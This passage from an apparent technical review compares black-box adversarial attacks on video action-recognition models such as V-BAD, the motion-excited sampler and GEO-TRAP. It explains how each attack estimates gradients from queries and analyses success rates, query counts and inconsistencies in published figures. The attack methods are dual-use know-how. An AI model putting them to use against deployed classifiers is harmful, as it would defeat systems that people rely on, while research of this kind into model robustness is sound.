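| C3D, HMDB-51 | 10,616 | 144,918 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 13,312 | 206,120 | 1.5 | 12.8 |

Targeted attacks needed 13 to 47 times as many queries as untargeted attacks and still ended with mean perturbations 3.6 to 8.3 times as large, measured on the 0 to 255 scale. With a fixed budget, the larger perturbations would have lowered the targeted success rate.

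These perturbations are the smallest that the attack found, and smaller ones may exist. Wei and colleagues also tested the image attack on which they based their heuristic attack, and which alters every frame in full. In targeted attacks on LRCN with HMDB-51, the image attack needed about 9% more queries than the heuristic attack, but its mean perturbation was 3.9 instead of 12.8. In untargeted attacks on the same model, its mean was 2.8. Its targeted perturbations were therefore 1.4 times as large as its untargeted ones on average, compared with 8.3 times for the heuristic attack, so much of the heuristic attack's gap came from its search method. Wei and colleagues suggest that restricting a targeted attack to the foreground of the original video can trap it in a poor solution, because those regions may contribute little to the target label.

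### Newer attacks with far fewer queries

*TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, April 2025) reported untargeted attacks on C3D that needed about 22 queries per video. The attacker sees only the predicted label. The attack needs fewer queries because it builds the perturbation from four lists of numbers, one each for height, width, colour and time. It multiplies the four corresponding numbers and scales the result to get the change to each pixel value. For a 16-frame C3D clip, this takes 112 + 112 + 3 + 16 = 243 numbers instead of 602,112.

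TenAd fooled C3D on 98.1% of UCF-101 videos and 99.2% of HMDB-51 videos. The mean perturbation over the altered frames was 4.3 on UCF-101 and 4.6 on HMDB-51. Haghjooei and Rezghi also list overall means of 68.6 and 73.4, but these are 16 times as large, so they appear to be sums over the 16 frames. The attack searches for a small perturbation but has no fixed limit on its size, so its success rates are not comparable with those of an attack limited to 10 out of 255. Haghjooei and Rezghi say the method could be extended to targeted attacks, but they tested only untargeted ones.

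Their comparison with older attacks shows how much depends on the set-up. The heuristic attack has now appeared in four papers that used it for untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101:

| Paper | Success rate | Queries per video | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2019) | 100% | 12,940 (median) | None given |
| Li and colleagues (2021) | 70.2% | 5,206 (mean) | 60,000 |
| Wei, Wang and Yan (2023) | 30% | 14,160 (mean) | 15,000 |
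| Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025) | 97.5% | 53,596 (mean) | None given |

The query limit explains only part of this. In the original tests, half the videos needed no more than 12,940 queries, so a limit of 15,000 should have left a success rate of at least 50%. Wei, Wang and Yan got 30%. The choice of videos, the settings or the limit on the perturbation may account for the rest. The networks may also differ, since Li and colleagues cite Tran and colleagues' original paper for C3D, while Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Hara, Kataoka and Satoh.

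Wei, Wang and Yan limited attacks to 30,000 queries. They report no targeted results for the heuristic attack on any of their four models because it exceeded that limit. This is consistent with the heuristic attack's original tests, in which the median number of queries for targeted attacks on C3D was well over 100,000.

In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025), Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues described an untargeted attack that learns where to alter a video. One agent, a small network trained by trial and error, selects frames, and another selects a patch within each frame. The attack adds noise, blur or dead pixels there until the label changes, then removes any unnecessary changes. The researchers tested it on the action recognition models C3D, SlowFast, TSN and TSM, using the UCF-101 and HMDB-51 datasets.

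With dead pixels, the attack succeeded on 81% to 99% of videos and averaged between 203 and 2,602 queries, depending on the model and dataset. On UCF-101, it fooled C3D on 81% of videos with 2,602 queries and SlowFast on 94% with 419. Gaussian noise raised the success rate to 96% on C3D but lowered it to 86% on SlowFast. The mean perturbation for dead pixels was 6.4 on C3D and 1.7 on SlowFast. The mean perturbations on HMDB-51 are harder to trust because the values for C3D and TSM match to three decimal places for all three kinds of distortion.

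These averages cover only the test videos. The agents had already learned from the victim model's responses to queries on training videos, and an attacker would have to make those queries too.

Ramesh Babu and colleagues compare their results with those of older attacks, but the figures were obtained under different query limits. They set a limit of 10,000 queries, yet list an average of 14,160 for the heuristic attack on C3D, which is impossible under that limit. This average matches the one Wei, Wang and Yan obtained with a limit of 15,000, and most of the other figures for older attacks also match theirs.

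The average number of queries depends heavily on how failed attacks are counted. Wei, Wang and Yan's attack, AstFocus, fooled SlowFast on 93% of UCF-101 videos with an average of 1,435 queries, more than three times the 419 reported for the newer attack with dead pixels. Failures, counted at 15,000 queries each, account for 1,050 of the 1,435, so a successful attack took about 414 queries on average. The newer attack failed on 6% of videos, and counting those failures at its limit of 10,000 queries would alone have added 600 to its average. The reported 419 must therefore leave failures out or count them at less than the limit. If it covers only successes, the two attacks used almost the same number of queries per success.

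## How a black-box attack searches, and how the goal changes the search

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs cannot calculate the gradient but can estimate it by submitting slightly different videos and comparing the scores. These comparisons use most of the attack's queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes gradient estimation and random search as two common ways to use the scores. In random search, the attacker tries a change and keeps it only if the loss falls. V-BAD (2019), the motion-excited sampler (2020) and GEO-TRAP (2021), three attacks designed for video, all estimate gradients.

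### Comparing two altered clips

To test one direction, the attacker draws a random number for every value in the clip. Together these numbers form a direction *u*. The attacker adds a small multiple of *u* to one copy of the clip, subtracts the same amount from another copy, and submits both. If *L* is the loss for the attacker's goal and ε is the small multiple, the slope of the loss along *u* is approximately:

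[ *L*(*x* + ε*u*) − *L*(*x* − ε*u*) ] / 2ε

Suppose the loss is 0.569 for the first copy and 0.571 for the second. Adding *u* lowers the loss, so the attacker changes the clip in that direction. If the losses were swapped, the attacker would subtract *u* instead.

Two queries therefore give the slope in only one direction, but the gradient of a 16-frame C3D clip has 602,112 components. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is typically almost perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, typically has a size of about 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions, or 0.0013 for this clip.

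Combining several random directions improves the gradient estimate, but slowly. With *n* directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(*n*/*d*), provided *n* is much smaller than *d*. To reach a cosine of 0.1, the attacker would need about 6,000 directions, or 12,000 queries, for a single step.

### Why a rough estimate can be enough

The attack step uses only the sign of each gradient value, and it can work even when many of the signs are wrong. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested this on 1,000 photographs. A random 20% of the signs were set correctly and the rest were chosen by coin toss, so about 60% of all the signs were right. A single step with a budget of 5% of the pixel range still made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images. This test was untargeted and used images rather than video, but it explains how an attack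 can work with a poor gradient estimate, especially if it takes many steps.

Ilyas and colleagues also proved that if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance, least squares, a standard statistical method, is the best way to estimate it from random comparisons. The averaging method that attackers already used gives nearly the same result. To use fewer queries, the attacker therefore has to assume something about the gradient beforehand.

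Two assumptions worked well on images. The first is that the gradient changes little from one attack step to the next, and successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The second is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole tile of pixels. With a limit of 10,000 queries, using both assumptions cut the failure rate of an untargeted attack from 22.2% to 4.6% and the average number of queries per successful attack from 1,735 to 1,117.

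The motion-excited sampler and GEO-TRAP rely on the first assumption. They keep a running estimate of the gradient, *g*, and correct it a little with every new random direction *r*:

*g* ← *g* + *c* · [ *L*(*x* + ε(*g* + δ*r*)) − *L*(*x* + ε(*g* − δ*r*)) ] · *r*

The two altered clips lie on either side of the current estimate, and δ sets how far apart they are. If the loss is higher on the +*r* side, the estimate shifts towards *r*; otherwise it shifts away. The constant *c* controls the size of the correction. The attacker then takes the same small step as in a white-box attack, with *g* in place of the true gradient.

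In *Motion-Excited Sampler*, each round takes three queries, two for the comparison and one to check whether the label has changed. The limit of 60,000 queries for an untargeted attack therefore allows 20,000 rounds.

### When a smaller space helps

The second kind of saving comes from drawing *r* from a restricted family of directions. Suppose the family has *k* free values instead of *d* and can reproduce a share *s* of the gradient's squared length. The squared cosine between the gradient and a random direction from the family then averages *s*/*k*, compared with 1/*d* without the restriction, so the attacker gains only if *s* is larger than *k*/*d*.

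The simplest restriction is to repeat one frame of noise throughout the clip. For 16 frames, *k* is a sixteenth of *d*, so the restriction helps only if the repeated frame captures more than a sixteenth of the gradient's squared length. If the gradients for the 16 frames were unrelated, the repeated frame would capture about a sixteenth, and the attacker would gain nothing.

Zhang and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on I3D that repeated the same noise across frames, which left fewer values to search, with attacks that used separate noise for each frame. Repetition lowered the average number of queries from 11,416 to 8,258 on 80 Kinetics-400 videos. On 30 UCF-101 videos, it raised the average from 15,798 to 22,908, although the success rate also rose, from 90.0% to 93.3%.

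### V-BAD: patches from an image model

In V-BAD, Jiang and colleagues first attack an image classifier, whose gradients they can calculate, to get a tentative perturbation for each frame of the video. This perturbation may be wrong for the video model, which was trained on different data and also responds to movement. They therefore divide it into patches, give each patch a weight, and query the video model to find better weights. A larger weight strengthens a patch's perturbation, and a negative one reverses it.

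The attack now searches for one weight per patch instead of one number per pixel value. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, a 112-by-112 frame has 49 patches, so a 16-frame clip needs 784 weights. But the pattern within each patch still comes from the image model, and the attack cannot use queries to correct it directly.

Haghjooei and Rezghi list 602,112 parameters for V-BAD and 243 for TenAd. The V-BAD figure counts the values it alters in a C3D clip, not the weights it has to find, so the comparison overstates the difference between the two searches.

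Jiang and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.005 between V-BAD's gradient estimate and the true gradient. The two are almost perpendicular, but the attack works because its small gains add up over many steps.

### The motion-excited sampler: noise that follows movement

The motion-excited sampler ties the noise to the movement in the original video. It can take this movement from optical flow or from motion vectors, which video compression uses to describe how blocks of pixels shift between frames. Both give one number for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement at each position.

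The attack uses those two numbers as coordinates in a frame of random noise. If the movement at position (1, 1) is (4, 5), the sampler copies the noise value at (4, 5) to position (1, 1). Two pixels with the same movement get the same noise value, however far apart they are. A hand moving steadily across the picture gets one value over much of its area, and a still background gets another. For each frame of the perturbation direction, the sampler picks one of the video's movement maps at random.

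Zhang and colleagues tested whether the movement itself mattered by replacing the real maps with artificial ones. These kept the outline of the moving areas but filled it with either random numbers or numbers that increased steadily across the frame. In untargeted attacks on I3D with the 80 Kinetics-400 videos, the attack needed an average of 3,089 queries with the real maps, 8,610 with the steadily increasing numbers and 10,250 with the random ones. On the 30 UCF-101 videos, the averages were 6,876, 11,471 and 13,773. Knowing how something moved was therefore much more useful to the attack than knowing only where it moved.

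The method's weakness is that it needs clear movement. Zhang and colleagues found that the videos they failed to attack often had faint or confused movement maps. In two examples, they chose the start and length of the interval by hand to get a clearer map, which saved more than 10,000 queries for one video and 30,000 for the other. They had no reliable way to choose the interval automatically.

The videos altered to attack a colour model also reduced the accuracy of an optical-flow model that the attack had not queried. Zhang and colleagues trained the optical-flow model on Something-Something V2, a collection of about 221,000 clips of people handling objects. Its accuracy was 40.59% on flow from the original videos and 12.35% on flow from the altered ones. An attacker can therefore disturb optical flow without calculating a gradient through it.

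### GEO-TRAP: one noise frame, moved and scaled

Li and colleagues argue that the movement in the original video is not necessarily the best pattern for a perturbation, so GEO-TRAP draws new patterns at random. Each round, it starts with a single frame of noise and copies it to every frame of the clip, scaling and shifting each copy by a different random amount. Part of the noise may fall outside the frame as a result.

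Independent noise for a clip of *T* frames, each with height *H*, width *W* and *C* colour channels, needs *T* × *H* × *W* × *C* values. GEO-TRAP needs *H* × *W* × *C* values for one noise frame, plus three for each clip frame to set the noise's scale, horizontal shift and vertical shift. For the 16-frame C3D clip, that is 37,632 + 3 × 16 = 37,680 values, about a sixteenth of the 602,112 that independent noise needs.

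Almost all of the reduction comes from reusing the noise frame. The 48 extra values let the pattern vary between frames, which plain repetition would not allow.

GEO-TRAP restricts the direction it tests in each round, but every round uses new noise and new transformations, and the running estimate combines the resulting directions. After many rounds, the perturbation can therefore have a pattern that no single transformed noise frame could produce.

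#### How close the estimates came to the true gradient

Li and colleagues had full access to the victim models, so they could calculate the true gradients. They measured the cosine between the true and estimated gradients, averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen videos, for each of four methods: separate noise for each frame, repeated noise, the motion-excited sampler and GEO-TRAP. GEO-TRAP came closest to the true gradient for both targeted and untargeted attacks, on both Jester and UCF-101, and the ranking held with other untargeted losses. The results appear only in charts, which show the order more clearly than the size of the differences.

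The cosine comparison covers only the first round, which makes it fair because all four methods estimate the same gradient. If the running estimate starts at zero, as it does in the motion-excited sampler, the first estimate depends on a single random direction. The test therefore compares how well the four kinds of noise match the gradient of an unaltered video. It does not measure how well the estimates follow the gradient once the video has changed.

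#### More freedom did not help

GEO-TRAP can also use a similarity transformation, which adds rotation and uses four values per frame, or an affine transformation, which adds skewing and unequal stretching and uses six. Li and colleagues compared these with scaling and shifting, both together and separately. The table shows the average number of queries on Jester with a budget of 10.

| Transformation | Values per frame | C3D, untargeted | C3D, targeted | I3D, untargeted | I3D, targeted |
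|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling only | 1 | 1,407 | 6,887 | 1,239 | 14,019 |
| Shifting only | 2 | 3,340 | 12,560 | 3,943 | 46,683 |
| Scaling and shifting | 3 | 1,602 | 6,198 | 1,599 | 19,542 |
| Similarity | 4 | 1,621 | 6,431 | 1,629 | 19,369 |
| Affine | 6 | 2,716 | 10,326 | 2,679 | 32,006 |

Affine transformations use six values per frame instead of three, and the untargeted attack on C3D needed 70% more queries with them. Li and colleagues suggest that affine transformations need more queries because the extra freedom enlarges the search space unnecessarily. But for a 16-frame clip of 112 by 112 pixels, the total number of values rises only from 37,680 to 37,728, or 0.13%, so the kind of pattern must matter more than the number of values.

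The results for simpler transformations support this. Shifting alone has fewer values than any of the combined transformations, yet it needed the most queries in all 12 comparisons, which covered four models under targeted and untargeted attacks on Jester and untargeted attacks on UCF-101. Scaling alone needed the fewest in eight of them. Shifting may need more queries because a large shift can push most of the noise out of the frame, leaving little to test, but Li and colleagues did not examine this.

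### Where a targeted search starts

V-BAD's untargeted search starts from the clean video. Its targeted search starts from another video that already has the target label, because the attacker sees only the top label and its probability. In the earlier example of a hand sliding to the right, "thumb up" had a probability of 0.04. An attacker starting from the clean video would not see this number, so they could not tell whether a small change had raised it.

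Starting from the target class goes back to an image attack that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, developed for the same kind of output. Their attack alternates between two operations:

1. It reduces the largest difference allowed between the altered image and the original, as far as it can without losing the target label.
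2. It estimates a gradient and changes the image to raise the target label's probability, which makes room for the next reduction.

If a change would make the model stop giving the target label, the attack tries a smaller step. If that also fails, it allows a larger difference again and reduces it more slowly. The attack succeeds once the difference is within the perturbation budget and the model still gives the target label.

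When an untargeted search fails, the final video is within the perturbation budget and looks like the original, but the model still classifies it correctly. When a search that started from a target-class video fails, the model may assign the target label while the video is still too far from the original, and traces of the target-class video may still be visible.

GEO-TRAP starts from the clean video for both targeted and untargeted attacks and changes only the loss. Every altered video stays within the budget throughout the search. But a targeted attacker needs more information, because they must be able to read the target label's probability even when it is very low. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe a black-box attacker as having partial information "such as the predicted labels".

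The starting point thus depends on the available output as well as the goal. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an image classifier with the same targeted goal and the same budget of 5% of the pixel range, but with three levels of access:

| What the attacker sees | Starting point | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of all labels | The original image | 99.2% | 11,550 |
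| The top label and its probability | An image of the target class | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | An image of the target class | 90% | 2.7 million |

The targeted attack needed about four times as many queries when all but the top probability were hidden. Hiding every probability raised the median to more than 230 times the number needed when all were visible. Without probabilities, the attack has to add random noise to the image many times and count how often the target label still appears. The first two rows cover 1,000 images each, but the last covers only 100.

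V-BAD's targeted attack has a harder goal than its untargeted attack, but it also starts much further from the original video because the attacker sees so little of the model's output. A comparison of their query counts has to account for both differences. GEO-TRAP's two attacks share a starting point, so the difference between their query counts is easier to attribute to the goal.

*Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) considers label-only attacks more realistic because deployed models often withhold full probabilities. It also notes that query-based attacks often need tens of thousands of queries.

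Later attacks still use footage from the target class. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) describes a label-only attack that copies rectangles from a video with the target label into selected frames of the original. The attacker searches for which frames to alter and for the position and size of each rectangle. The patches are visible, so the attack does not limit how much each pixel value can change.

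Targeted goals are particularly hard for attacks that alter only a small patch. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, cite an image attack that searched over the properties of such patches and succeeded on over 99% of images when untargeted but only about 10% when targeted. A limited set of patches may include many that produce a wrong label but none that produce the target label.

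Tang and colleagues place a logo on the video and try to give the logo features of the target class. They first alter a small random picture until the victim model assigns the target label to an enlarged version of it. They then transfer that picture's style to the logo, search for a good position, and finally use random search to alter small squares. This last stage allows changes that the choice of logo, style and position cannot produce.

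### Results on I3D

Zhang and colleagues ran V-BAD and their own sampler on I3D under the same conditions, with one correctly classified video from each class of four datasets. The table gives the success rate and average number of queries for each untargeted attack, counting a failed attack as 60,000 queries, the limit.

| Dataset | V-BAD | Sampler with optical flow | Sampler with motion vectors |
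|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2 | 97.7%, 7,239 | 98.9%, 735 | 100%, 592 |
| HMDB-51 | 100%, 5,064 | 100%, 3,306 | 100%, 3,915 |
| Kinetics-400 | 99.8%, 4,047 | 99.3%, 3,415 | 99.0%, 2,717 |
| UCF-101 | 97.0%, 8,819 | 96.0%, 6,101 | 98.0%, 4,748 |

The success rates are too close to rank the methods, but the sampler needed fewer queries on every dataset. Motion vectors worked better than optical flow on three of the four datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to motion vectors tracking blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which shows overall movement more clearly than separate estimates for each pixel.

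The gap between V-BAD and the sampler with motion vectors was largest on Something-Something V2, where V-BAD needed 12 times as many queries. Recognising an action in that dataset depends heavily on movement. V-BAD also did worse there than a direct extension of the image attack from *Prior Convictions*, which succeeded on every video with 968 queries on average. That extension also needed fewer queries than V-BAD on HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400. It needed more only on UCF-101, whose actions are often recognisable from a still frame. Perturbations from an image model may guide the search better on such videos, although the experiment did not test this directly.

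The targeted attacks were allowed larger perturbations and more queries than the untargeted ones. On Something-Something V2, V-BAD needed 71,791 queries on average to attack I3D, about ten times its untargeted average, while the sampler needed fewer than 25,000 with either source of movement. On HMDB-51, the sampler used over 10,000 fewer queries than V-BAD, at a similar success rate. Zhang and colleagues did not report targeted results for Kinetics-400 or UCF-101.

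Jiang and colleagues had tested V-BAD's targeted attack on those two datasets and HMDB-51, with the same budget but a higher query limit. It succeeded on more than 93% of videos. The average number of queries ranged from 34,000 to 84,000 across I3D and their other victim model. These averages leave out failed attacks, so they are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' results.

The ranking of the three methods has not held up in every test. Li and colleagues did not compare GEO-TRAP with V-BAD, because the sampler had already beaten V-BAD. But Ramesh Babu and colleagues report results for all three in untargeted attacks on TSN, a model that samples frames from across a whole video, and V-BAD needed the fewest queries on UCF-101. It averaged 2,450 queries with an 84% success rate, compared with 3,782 and 75% for GEO-TRAP and 4,744 and 78% for the sampler. Zhang and colleagues had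 found that the sampler needed fewer queries than V-BAD on the same model and dataset. With motion vectors, the sampler took 5,353 queries with a 99% success rate, compared with 17,638 and 91% for V-BAD.

Ramesh Babu and colleagues' figures for older attacks probably reflect a limit of 15,000 queries, a quarter of Zhang and colleagues' limit. A lower limit favours attacks that succeed early on easy videos, but differences in the models and settings may also have contributed to the gap in the figures. The gap is even wider for V-BAD against C3D on UCF-101, with a reported average of 4,890 queries in Ramesh Babu and colleagues' comparison and 71,481 in Haghjooei and Rezghi's.

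VCR-Bench, a current benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, does not settle the ranking either. Its 14 attacks include both gradient estimation and random search, but not V-BAD, the motion-excited sampler or GEO-TRAP. It allows black-box attacks 200 iterations, which would be 600 queries at three queries per iteration. Only one of the motion-excited sampler's average query counts on I3D is below 600, the 592 on Something-Something V2.

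## Success rates on the Jester gesture dataset

Li and colleagues (2021) tested untargeted and targeted versions of three black-box attacks (GEO-TRAP, the motion-excited sampler and the heuristic attack) against the same four models on Jester. GEO-TRAP's untargeted attacks succeeded on every video for three of the models, and its targeted attacks succeeded on at least 92.6% of videos for each of the four. These success rates are plausible, but some of the average query counts reported with them cannot be right as described.

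### The set-up

Li and colleagues trained C3D, SlowFast, TPN and I3D with the default settings of MMAction2, an open-source toolbox. The four models' accuracy on unaltered clips ranged from 89.5% to 91.2%. The team attacked 108 correctly classified videos, four per gesture, and chose target labels at random for the targeted attacks.

GEO-TRAP and the sampler had the same perturbation budget, 10 out of 255, for untargeted and targeted attacks, so the two goals can be compared more fairly than in the sampler's original tests. However, the query limit was 60,000 for an untargeted attack and 200,000 for a targeted one. GEO-TRAP's step sizes and other settings came from the sampler's paper. Li and colleagues left out a fourth attack, which chooses key frames by reinforcement learning, because they could not reproduce its published results.

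Li and colleagues set no perturbation budget for the heuristic attack, reasoning that its changes are harder to see because it alters only selected frames and regions.

### Results with a budget of 10

Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Goal and attack | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, heuristic | 99.0%, 4,699 | 98.1%, 3,572 | 82.0%, 4,679 | 98.1%, 4,248 |
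| Untargeted, sampler | 99.0%, 4,549 | 100%, 1,906 | 91.3%, 6,269 | 99.4%, 3,029 |
| Untargeted, GEO-TRAP | 100%, 1,602 | 100%, 521 | 92.4%, 3,315 | 100%, 1,599 |
| Targeted, heuristic | 46.3%, 15,595 | 98.1%, 30,768 | 44.4%, 12,006 | 77.8%, 31,088 |
| Targeted, sampler | 98.2%, 26,704 | 100%, 33,087 | 80.9%, 63,721 | 90.7%, 39,037 |
| Targeted, GEO-TRAP | 100%, 6,198 | 100%, 7,788 | 92.6%, 41,294 | 98.2%, 19,542 |

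GEO-TRAP had or tied for the highest success rate in all eight comparisons and used the fewest queries on average in seven. In the untargeted setting, all three attacks succeeded on at least 98% of videos against C3D, SlowFast and I3D, so query counts are a better way to compare them. On SlowFast, GEO-TRAP needed an average of 521 queries, compared with 3,572 for the heuristic attack.

Success rates varied much more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. The heuristic attack still reached 98.1% on SlowFast but fell below 50% on C3D and TPN. GEO-TRAP's success rates barely changed, but it needed about 4 times as many queries as its untargeted version on C3D, 12 times as many on I3D and 15 times as many on SlowFast.

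GEO-TRAP's targeted attacks were allowed 200,000 queries, but their success rates on C3D and SlowFast would still have been high under the untargeted limit of 60,000. The targeted attack averaged 6,198 queries on C3D, so at most about 10% of videos can have needed more than 60,000. It would therefore still have succeeded on at least about 90% of videos for C3D and, by the same reasoning, 87% for SlowFast. The same calculation gives much lower minimums for I3D (about 72%) and TPN (about 48%), where the higher limit may have mattered a good deal.

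Part of GEO-TRAP's advantage comes from its first estimate of the gradient. Li and colleagues found that in targeted attacks on Jester, the average cosine between the estimated and true gradients was 0.0020 for GEO-TRAP, 0.0014 for the sampler and 0.0010 for separate random noise in each frame. The last figure is almost exactly what chance would give for a clip of C3D's size. The number of random directions needed to reach a given cosine is inversely proportional to the square of each direction's own cosine, so GEO-TRAP should need about half as many as the sampler. It used 77% fewer queries than the sampler on C3D and 35% fewer on TPN, so the quality of the first estimate doesn't fully explain the difference.

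### Why the heuristic attack looks cheap on TPN

GEO-TRAP had the lowest average query count in every setting except the targeted attack on TPN, where it averaged 41,294 queries and the heuristic attack averaged 12,006. But the heuristic attack succeeded on only 44.4% of videos, compared with 92.6% for GEO-TRAP.

The heuristic attack's average query count is low because the attack stopped sending queries early when it failed. Li and colleagues observed that its gradient estimate became zero after some number of iterations, and it then sent no more queries. If each failure had used the full 200,000 queries, the failures alone would have contributed 0.556 × 200,000, or about 111,000, to the average, making it nearly three times GEO-TRAP's.

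Stopping early is not always a fault, however. An attacker with many videos to choose from may care only about the total number of queries per success. Dividing each average by its success rate gives about 27,000 queries per success on TPN for the heuristic attack and 44,600 for GEO-TRAP. By this measure the heuristic attack really was cheaper on TPN, though GEO-TRAP was cheaper on the other three models:

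| Targeted attack | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, queries per success | 33,700 | 31,400 | 27,000 | 40,000 |
| GEO-TRAP, queries per success | 6,200 | 7,800 | 44,600 | 19,900 |

The heuristic attack was also free to make larger changes. Li and colleagues measured the damage from untargeted attacks on C3D by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of each video's worst frame. PSNR is a standard measure of picture quality, in decibels, that falls as the error grows. The average was 28.3 dB for GEO-TRAP, 28.6 dB for the sampler and 22.1 dB for the heuristic attack. These values correspond to typical errors of roughly 9.8, 9.5 and 20 out of 255. The heuristic attack therefore changed its worst frame about twice as much as the others did, which weakens the argument that it needed no budget because its changes were hard to see. However, this measure ignores the frames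 that the heuristic attack left unchanged.

GEO-TRAP's PSNR of 28.3 dB is close to the lowest possible under its budget. Changing every pixel value in a frame by the maximum of 10 would give a PSNR of 28.1 dB. GEO-TRAP therefore used nearly all of its budget in at least one frame of a typical video.

It is unclear how the heuristic attack could fail so often, since it had succeeded on every video in its original tests, which also had no fixed budget. Li and colleagues do not explain what they counted as a failure. The 44.4% may be due as much to how they ran the attack as to TPN.

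### Smaller and larger budgets

Li and colleagues repeated the tests of GEO-TRAP and the sampler with budgets of 8 and 16.

| Goal, attack and budget | C3D | SlowFast | TPN | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, sampler, 8 | 96.3%, 7,310 | 100%, 1,926 | 91.3%, 8,056 | 98.1%, 5,482 |
| Untargeted, sampler, 16 | 100%, 2,201 | 100%, 1,421 | 96.3%, 3,786 | 100%, 1,347 |
| Untargeted, GEO-TRAP, 8 | 100%, 2,614 | 100%, 553 | 92.4%, 4,518 | 100%, 2,312 |
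| Untargeted, GEO-TRAP, 16 | 100%, 311 | 100%, 137 | 96.3%, 3,147 | 100%, 551 |
| Targeted, sampler, 8 | 92.6%, 42,136 | 98.1%, 39,833 | 52.2%, 121,800 | 85.2%, 48,788 |
| Targeted, sampler, 16 | 100%, 8,696 | 100%, 18,901 | 90.7%, 40,643 | 94.4%, 25,308 |
| Targeted, GEO-TRAP, 8 | 100%, 9,333 | 98.1%, 11,433 | 88.9%, 51,799 | 96.3%, 25,552 |
| Targeted, GEO-TRAP, 16 | 100%, 4,219 | 100%, 3,855 | 96.3%, 16,979 | 100%, 9,110 |

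In targeted attacks, GEO-TRAP's better search roughly made up for having half the perturbation budget, and it did about as well with a budget of 8 as the sampler did with 16. On I3D, for example, GEO-TRAP reached a success rate of 96.3% with 25,552 queries, and the sampler reached 94.4% with 25,308.

The measured gap between the models also depends on the budget. The sampler's targeted success rate on TPN rose from 52.2% with a budget of 8 to 80.9% with 10 and 90.7% with 16, while on SlowFast it stayed between 98.1% and 100%. The sampler's result with a budget of 8 overstates TPN's resistance to targeted attacks, since TPN resisted GEO-TRAP 11% of the time with the same budget.

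With a perturbation budget of 16, GEO-TRAP fooled SlowFast in an average of only 137 queries. The sampler uses three queries per round, so this is about 46 rounds, each guided by an estimate nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. Random noise of that size may be enough to change many of SlowFast's labels on Jester. A control test with noise chosen without using the model's outputs would show how much the search adds, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

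### Five runs on I3D

Most of the averages come from a single run. The five repeated runs of the targeted attacks on I3D with a budget of 16 give an idea of how much chance affected the averages.

| Attack | Success rate, mean | Success rate, range | Average queries, mean | Average queries, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 76.7% | 74.0–81.5% | 36,205 | 27,431–42,098 |
| Sampler | 95.2% | 94.4–96.3% | 23,746 | 20,290–25,312 |
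| GEO-TRAP | 100% | 100% | 8,912 | 5,758–11,782 |

The ranges do not overlap, so the ranking of the three attacks is reliable for this model and budget. GEO-TRAP needed 62% fewer queries than the sampler, averaged over the five runs.

Each individual average is less certain. The GEO-TRAP run with the most queries used twice as many as the run with the fewest, and the standard deviation was 26% of the mean. Differences of 10 or 20% between single runs elsewhere in the results, including several of the small differences between GEO-TRAP's transformations, could easily be chance.

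The I3D figures in the budget table come from the first of the five runs. The heuristic attack used 31,088 queries both in that run and in the main results for a budget of 10, as expected, since no budget applied to that attack.

### How many videos the rates rest on

With 108 videos, even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If an attack succeeds on all 108, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar videos runs from about 96.6% to 100%. For GEO-TRAP's 92.6% on TPN, it runs from 86% to 96%. (Both use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for rates close to 100%.)

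The published percentages suggest that the targeted tests used only 54 videos, two per gesture. Across the three budgets, the two main tables contain 19 targeted rates below 100%, and 17 of them are multiples of 1/54 (1.85 percentage points), counting the 98.2% that appears in places instead of 98.15%. For example, 44.4% is 24 out of 54, 46.3% is 25, 77.8% is 42, 90.7% is 49 and 92.6% is 50. A test with 108 videos could also produce these rates, but only if all 17 success counts were even. Odd counts should be about as common, and they would give rates such as 89.8% or 99.1%, which never appear.

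The two exceptions, 80.9% and 52.2%, are both for the sampler on TPN. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 54 or 108. They would fit 38 successes out of 47 videos and 24 out of 46, which could mean that some of these slow attacks never finished, but this is a guess.

The untargeted rates do not fit a simple sample size either. One failure in 108 videos gives 99.1%, so the sampler's 99.4% on I3D would require at least 154 attempts. GEO-TRAP's 92.4% on TPN would mean 99.8 successes out of 108, which is not a whole number. Averaging several runs with different numbers of videos could produce such figures, but Li and colleagues do not describe doing this.

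With 54 videos, the confidence intervals widen to 93–100% for a perfect score and 82–97% for GEO-TRAP's targeted attack on TPN. The sample size also determines whether GEO-TRAP's results show that TPN is harder to fool than C3D. If the two models were equally vulnerable, four failures out of 54 on TPN and none on C3D would happen by chance about 12% of the time, while eight out of 108 and none would happen less than 1% of the time. The sampler's results are firmer evidence of a difference. With a budget of 8, it succeeded on 52.2% of videos for TPN and 92.6% for C3D, a gap far too wide to be chance at either sample size.

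The samples are probably small because the attacks need so many queries. Jester's labelled validation set has 14,787 videos, but even 108 targeted attacks on TPN take about 4.5 million queries at GEO-TRAP's average per attack.

### A query average that is too low

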